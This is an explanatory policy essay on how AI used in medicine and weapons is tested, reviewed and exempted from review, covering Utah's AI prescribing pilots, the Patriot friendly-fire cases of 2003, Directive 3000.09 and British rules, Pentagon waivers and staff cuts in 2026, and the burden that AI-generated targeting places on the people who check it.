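Some medical software needs no FDA review. Since 2016 the law has exempted certain programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance, so more programs that give doctors a single recommendation can avoid review. A chatbot sold for general information may also fall outside the rules, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain, because the rules depend on the use the maker intends.

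### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 patients after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

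The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and leaves federal law in force. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's output, and it states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

Utah already had a similar pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. There, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives these limits:

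| Pilot and stage | Patients without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, after the first stage | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Acne, after the second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Renewals, after the first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| Renewals, after the second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

These numbers are reasonable for acne creams. A wrong choice usually means sore skin or a wasted month, and the patient can stop using the cream. Approving every prescription also protects the first 100 patients, when the error rate is least certain.

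The same results would not be good enough for drugs that can kill. If one wrong renewal in ten caused serious harm, an error rate of 0.24% would seriously harm two or three people in every 10,000. Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied that the AI has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

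Delay does harm here too, because people who run out of their medicine can become seriously ill. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). To weigh the two harms, the state would need to know how many patients the pilot keeps on their medicine. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians were still approving every request (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). An outside team had also found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

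The limits in the table hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 500 apparently clean cases provide as much evidence as 250 would with perfect review, and the limit doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. The state could measure the share of errors reviewers notice by adding a few prescriptions it knows are wrong to the review queue.

The limits also describe the average patient, and the error rate may be higher for some groups. For example, doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy. If ten of the 500 patients are pregnant, ten cases without an error rule out only an error rate above 26% for that group. The company should therefore test such cases separately, using invented patients who mention a pregnancy late in the conversation or only when asked.

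Weekly samples are good at catching large, sudden faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a physician checks 20 patients a week. If an update makes the system mishandle one patient in ten, the first week's sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it mishandles one in 1,000, a year of samples has about a 35% chance of including none. Because an update can introduce either kind of fault, the safest rule would be to return to having a physician approve every prescription whenever the company changes the model.

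## How thoroughly is military AI tested, and who can waive the tests?

Armed forces have written rules for testing AI, but they keep most results secret, and senior officials can waive some of the rules when they need a weapon quickly. The Patriot, an older automated weapon, shows what kinds of failures these tests must detect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery uses a radar and several launchers to shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American batteries destroyed two friendly planes and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It classified whatever the radar detected, then either advised the crew to fire or, in automatic mode, fired unless the crew intervened.

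On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew thought the missile was coming for them and fired, killing both men on the plane. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
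|---|---|
| The plane answers a coded radio signal to show that it is friendly | The plane's equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal |
| Headquarters and other units share what they can see | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| The software recognises missiles by how they fly | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have |
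| The crew checks the software's answer | The crew had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The ministry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

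In 2005, a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also engaged two friendly planes, for a total of 11 engagements. The panel noted that about 60 Patriot units had operated under some 41,000 coalition flights, which gave them millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane. If the risk was one in a million each time, a test with 10,000 friendly passes would have had only a 1% chance of producing a shootdown.

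Testers could have found the weakness much faster by switching off a plane's transponder, unplugging the battery's data link and giving the crew one minute to decide. The panel reported that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for many years, has written that operational tests before the war showed the software misclassifying objects, but that the Army neither fixed the problem properly nor taught crews to expect it.

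### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, although many people believe it bans some.

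Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Developers must check that changes made after the first full operational tests have not weakened critical safety features, and someone must watch for changes in the battlefield that call for more testing. For security against tampering, the directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E and other standards.

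The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" instead, although its section on testing still uses "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a complex weapon never fails, but it is also easier to satisfy. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and 30,000 rule out a rate above 0.01%, and a team could call either result sufficient.

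The directive ties the standard of testing to the consequences of attacking the wrong target and has a senior official set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, since mistaken attacks can be ruled out entirely only by never firing.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials have to confirm, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are also exempt if they fire at objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles would probably be exempt. It would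 still need the tests, but the officials would not have to review the results.

The exemptions depend heavily on definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the department should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that recommends targets.

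### Britain's rules and the law of war

The British rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Because the rules cover all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, they require more evidence and more senior approval for riskier projects. Teams assess each project's risks, including ethical ones, and each main branch of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this process.

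The American review is based first on how independently a weapon acts, while the British one is based first on how much harm the AI could do. The difference matters for a program that only recommends targets, because its mistakes can kill more people than a single weapon's. The British approach can require senior approval for such a program. But the British policy, JSP 936, has no numerical pass mark either, so the result depends heavily on how honestly a team rates its own project.

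Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and although the United States has not, Directive 3000.09 and other Pentagon rules require a legal review.

The lawyers must decide, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. This is easy for a rifle, but a lawyer can't tell from a learned program's code whether it distinguishes an ambulance from an army lorry, so the answer depends on the error rates that testers measure. If the testers used only clear pictures, the lawyer has no basis for approving the weapon's use in smoke. If the makers retrain the program every month, someone has to decide each time whether it has become a new weapon.

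Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate and no method of testing. States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely check whether a review was thorough or took place at all.

### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. They add that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements for testing, contracts and hiring unless an act of Congress imposes them.

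Thirty days may be enough to test a model for one narrow use, if testers prepare in advance. Suppose a model labels vehicles in pictures, and its users want to be 95% confident that it makes a dangerous error in fewer than one picture in 10,000. By the rule of three, it must label 30,000 pictures without a dangerous error. If experts need ten minutes to work out the right answer for each picture, that is 5,000 hours of work, or a month for 28 people. But they can do this work before the model is released. On release day, the model can label all the pictures in a few hours, and testers can spend the rest of the month examining its mistakes.

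Each use needs its own preparation, however, and the Pentagon had 378 recorded uses of AI in February 2026. In May it raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every two months, testers would have four to examine every month. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing facilities or staff to match. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

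In June, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", so tests limited to those conditions cannot satisfy it.

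The memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry therefore go slightly too far when they object that the memorandum does not make any office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. But nobody has overall responsibility for checking that a particular system has passed, and the agencies may keep the testing methods classified.

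The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have come out, so the 2023 directive still seems to be in force. That version was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023).

### Who can waive what

The power to waive a test depends on where the requirement comes from:

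| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational and live-fire tests of major weapons | Acts of Congress | Congress, apart from narrow exceptions in the law |
| Realistic tests of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently the Barrier Removal Board, because the directive is not a law |
| Approval by three senior officials | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, in cases of "urgent military need" |
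| Principles for responsible AI | A 2021 memo | Project teams in practice, because the principles are not binding rules |

The Deputy Secretary's waiver was already in the 2012 directive, and Gubrud (2015) criticised it. The waiver removes the need for senior officials' approval but not the duty to test. In practice the two are hard to separate, because those officials confirm that the tests were good enough before a system is fielded. The directive also lets them request the waiver.

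The board's power may be broader, because most of the Pentagon's rules on testing AI are policies. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the directive's tests for any weapon, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the Pentagon does not discuss individual cases. In 2023 a spokesperson declined to comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

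### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require, expecting to save $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list.

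The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The list of programmes the office oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173 in a year, Military Times reports. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from about 2.5 for each civilian employee before the cuts. Both figures include administrative staff and exclude military staff.

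The office lost some expertise that matters especially for AI. It closed its unit for emerging technologies, though it added one for cyber security. GAO also found gaps in its knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that can mislead an automated weapon. When work on a support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months.

Many new weapons now reach troops through a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. The test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some of the tests that the law requires for major programmes.

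The staff also said that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. GAO, whose review covered weapons both with and without AI, did not report any that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. But fewer people looking for faults would find fewer of them, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

### What ten AI projects reported

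GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 2026, looked at how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six of these, which the department calls tenets, and they include testing and monitoring of AI systems. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

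| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer, that six projects reported risks, may be good news, because a team that looks for risks should usually find some. The four projects that reported none may deserve more attention. The second and third answers are more worrying. If the requirements leave out a principle, testers have no reason to test for it. Without monitoring, nobody will notice when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage and the program starts to fail.

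Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a formal instruction.

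*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the division helping projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and define who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

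The January strategy also changed what "responsible AI" means. According to GAO's summary, the strategy calls for the department to use models free of usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. The original principles were about whether a system is safe and trustworthy, and a model without its maker's restrictions can still make errors such as mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

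### The case for moving fast

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech. He called military AI a race and said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do exactly what its users intend. Two months earlier he had announced a plan to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That meant the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops faced less danger in battle.

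The argument for speed is serious where the threat is already killing people. Cheap drones change within weeks, so a defence that spends two years in testing may be ready only for drones the enemy no longer uses. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who rejects "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Kane and Chaudhry criticise the new policy but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

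People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded the plane climbing. Better use of automation might have prevented the mistake. If an AI system makes fewer such errors than a frightened crew, each month of extra testing delays a safer way of making these decisions.

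Hegseth's argument rests on the weak assumption that a weapon delivered sooner will work. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedo ran too deep, and its detonators often went off early or not at all. The lack of testing increased the operational risk, because submarine crews had to get close to enemy ships to fire torpedoes that often failed. The Navy took until late 1943 to fix all the faults.

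An arms race also gives each country a reason to skip tests, even if both would prefer that everyone tested, because a country that tests thoroughly while its rival does not may fall behind. But if the United States and a rival each save six months by dropping the same tests, neither gains a lead and both have less reliable weapons.

### The case that the models are not ready

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not object to such weapons in principle and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

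A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The department had wanted contract terms allowing "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against the company. The June memorandum now directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can, without the government's approval, switch off, degrade or change an AI system that troops depend on.

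The Pentagon has a good argument about who should decide. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, and troops can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might disable during a battle. But this doesn't answer the claim about reliability, because a government can be entitled to use a model in a weapon even when the model is too unreliable to trust. Amodei's statement was a judgement rather than a test result, and it concerned the models of early 2026. Testing a newer model in its intended use would settle whether it is reliable enough.

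Fields such as nuclear power and aviation decide how much risk is acceptable and then require evidence that a system stays within that limit. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have replaced this approach with looser ideas of safety, which their models can meet. They argue that talk of an arms race persuades governments to accept the lower standard, and that this weakens national security because armed forces come to depend on systems that are unreliable and open to attack.

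Directive 3000.09 supports part of this criticism, since "sufficient confidence" can mean almost anything without a number. Testing alone can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which is a reason to keep learned systems away from decisions that need a rate that low. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the old thresholds were therefore never practical for these systems, but that doesn't justify lowering the thresholds and using the systems anyway.

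### When people check a thousand targets a day

Much military AI only advises people, whose ability to catch its errors depends on how much time they have. According to Kane and Chaudhry, American commanders used Claude through a targeting system called Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a 2026 campaign against Iran. They cite a book on the system that gives a later rate of 5,000 targets in one day.

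A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people are on duty at all hours to check them, each target gets about 29 minutes of one person's attention. At 5,000 targets a day, each gets less than six minutes. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many people did the checking, but testers need to measure it because a check that catches nine errors in ten when analysts have half an hour may catch far fewer when they have six minutes.

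Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates encourage people to defer to them, much as the Patriot crews deferred to their software. They also warn that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, users will discover its failures in the field and may stop using it even for tasks it does well. Thorough testing helps with both problems because it lets trainers tell users which answers to doubt. The tests should therefore include the actual users, working at the speed of a real campaign.

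### When urgency justifies less testing

Suppose drone attacks kill two soldiers a week at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent 80% of those deaths. Delaying the gun for another four weeks of tests would then lead to 6.4 more deaths on average. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board, and that the tests would find this fault half the time. The tests would prevent 0.6 deaths on average (10% × 50% × 12), so the commander should install the gun now.

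The answer changes with the surroundings:

| Situation | Lives lost by waiting four weeks | Lives saved by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Base under attack, helicopters nearby | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Base under attack, airliners with 200 people nearby | 6.4 | 10 |
| Base at peace, helicopters nearby | 0 | 0.6 |

Hegseth's claim about the risk of moving too slowly is most convincing when an attack is under way, the weapon has one narrow task, and troops have no better defence. It is much weaker for a program that plans future strikes, or for an office that wants a new model mainly because it is new. A general 30-day rule applies equally to all these cases.

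The commander can also reduce the danger while testing continues elsewhere. The commander can keep helicopters out of the gun's range, and engineers can restrict the gun to firing at small, slow objects at low altitude. If the airliners' route passes overhead, the gun can stay off unless a person has confirmed that the sky is clear. An urgent waiver should include limits like these and an end date by which the gun must pass the remaining tests or go back to the depot. Directive 3000.09 does not require limits or an end date for its waiver.

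### Who bears the risk

The gun protects the soldiers at the base but also puts them at some risk. They can't refuse orders to serve beside it, but they have at least accepted the dangers of military service, and a commander who skips a test to protect them is weighing one risk to their lives against another. In the Patriot cases, the benefit and the risk fell on different people. The batteries were protecting troops on the ground, and the people who died were aircrew, two of them from an allied country that had no say in how the Americans trained Patriot crews.

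Civilians in a war zone are in a far worse position. They get no protection from the weapon, never agreed to its use, and can't vote out the government that waived the tests. If only the total number of deaths mattered, an army could accept nine more civilian deaths to save ten of its soldiers. The law of war permits some harm to civilians, but it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid it, and testing a weapon beforehand is one of the precautions most clearly within their power. An emergency that threatens soldiers is therefore a better reason to skip tests of whether a weapon protects them than tests of whether it can recognise an ambulance.

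Failures that kill civilians are also less likely to be noticed than failures that kill an army's own troops. An army counts its own dead and investigates when a plane does not return. If a program wrongly labels a family's car as a military vehicle and a missile destroys it, the people who fired may record a successful strike. The error rate for civilians can look low because nobody checked.

### Why the tester should be independent

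The manager of a weapon programme has good reasons to want the weapon to pass its tests, since a failure can delay delivery, raise costs and harm a career. A tester who works for that manager is likely to count borderline results as passes, even without lying. The contractors who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft made similar mistakes because they already believed it was safe.

Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983, and the office reports to Congress on major weapons every year. To be independent, the office also needs enough staff with enough rank. Its deputy directors used to have a standing roughly equal to a two-star general's when they dealt with the armed services. The 2025 cuts abolished those posts and gave the work to more junior staff on top of their existing jobs. It is harder for junior staff to tell a general that a weapon has failed.

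The Pentagon's AI office has moved in a similar direction. It oversees both the adoption of AI and responsible AI, so it already partly checks its own work. Until August 2025 it reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but it now reports to the official in charge of research and engineering, whose job includes getting new technology built.

A US Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, proposed in June 2026, would partly remedy this by writing the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and adding criteria for testing. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive these requirements, because it cannot waive those set by Congress. The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could have helped in a case like the Patriot's, where exercises had revealed the faulty identification equipment before anyone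 died. The draft would make the test office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
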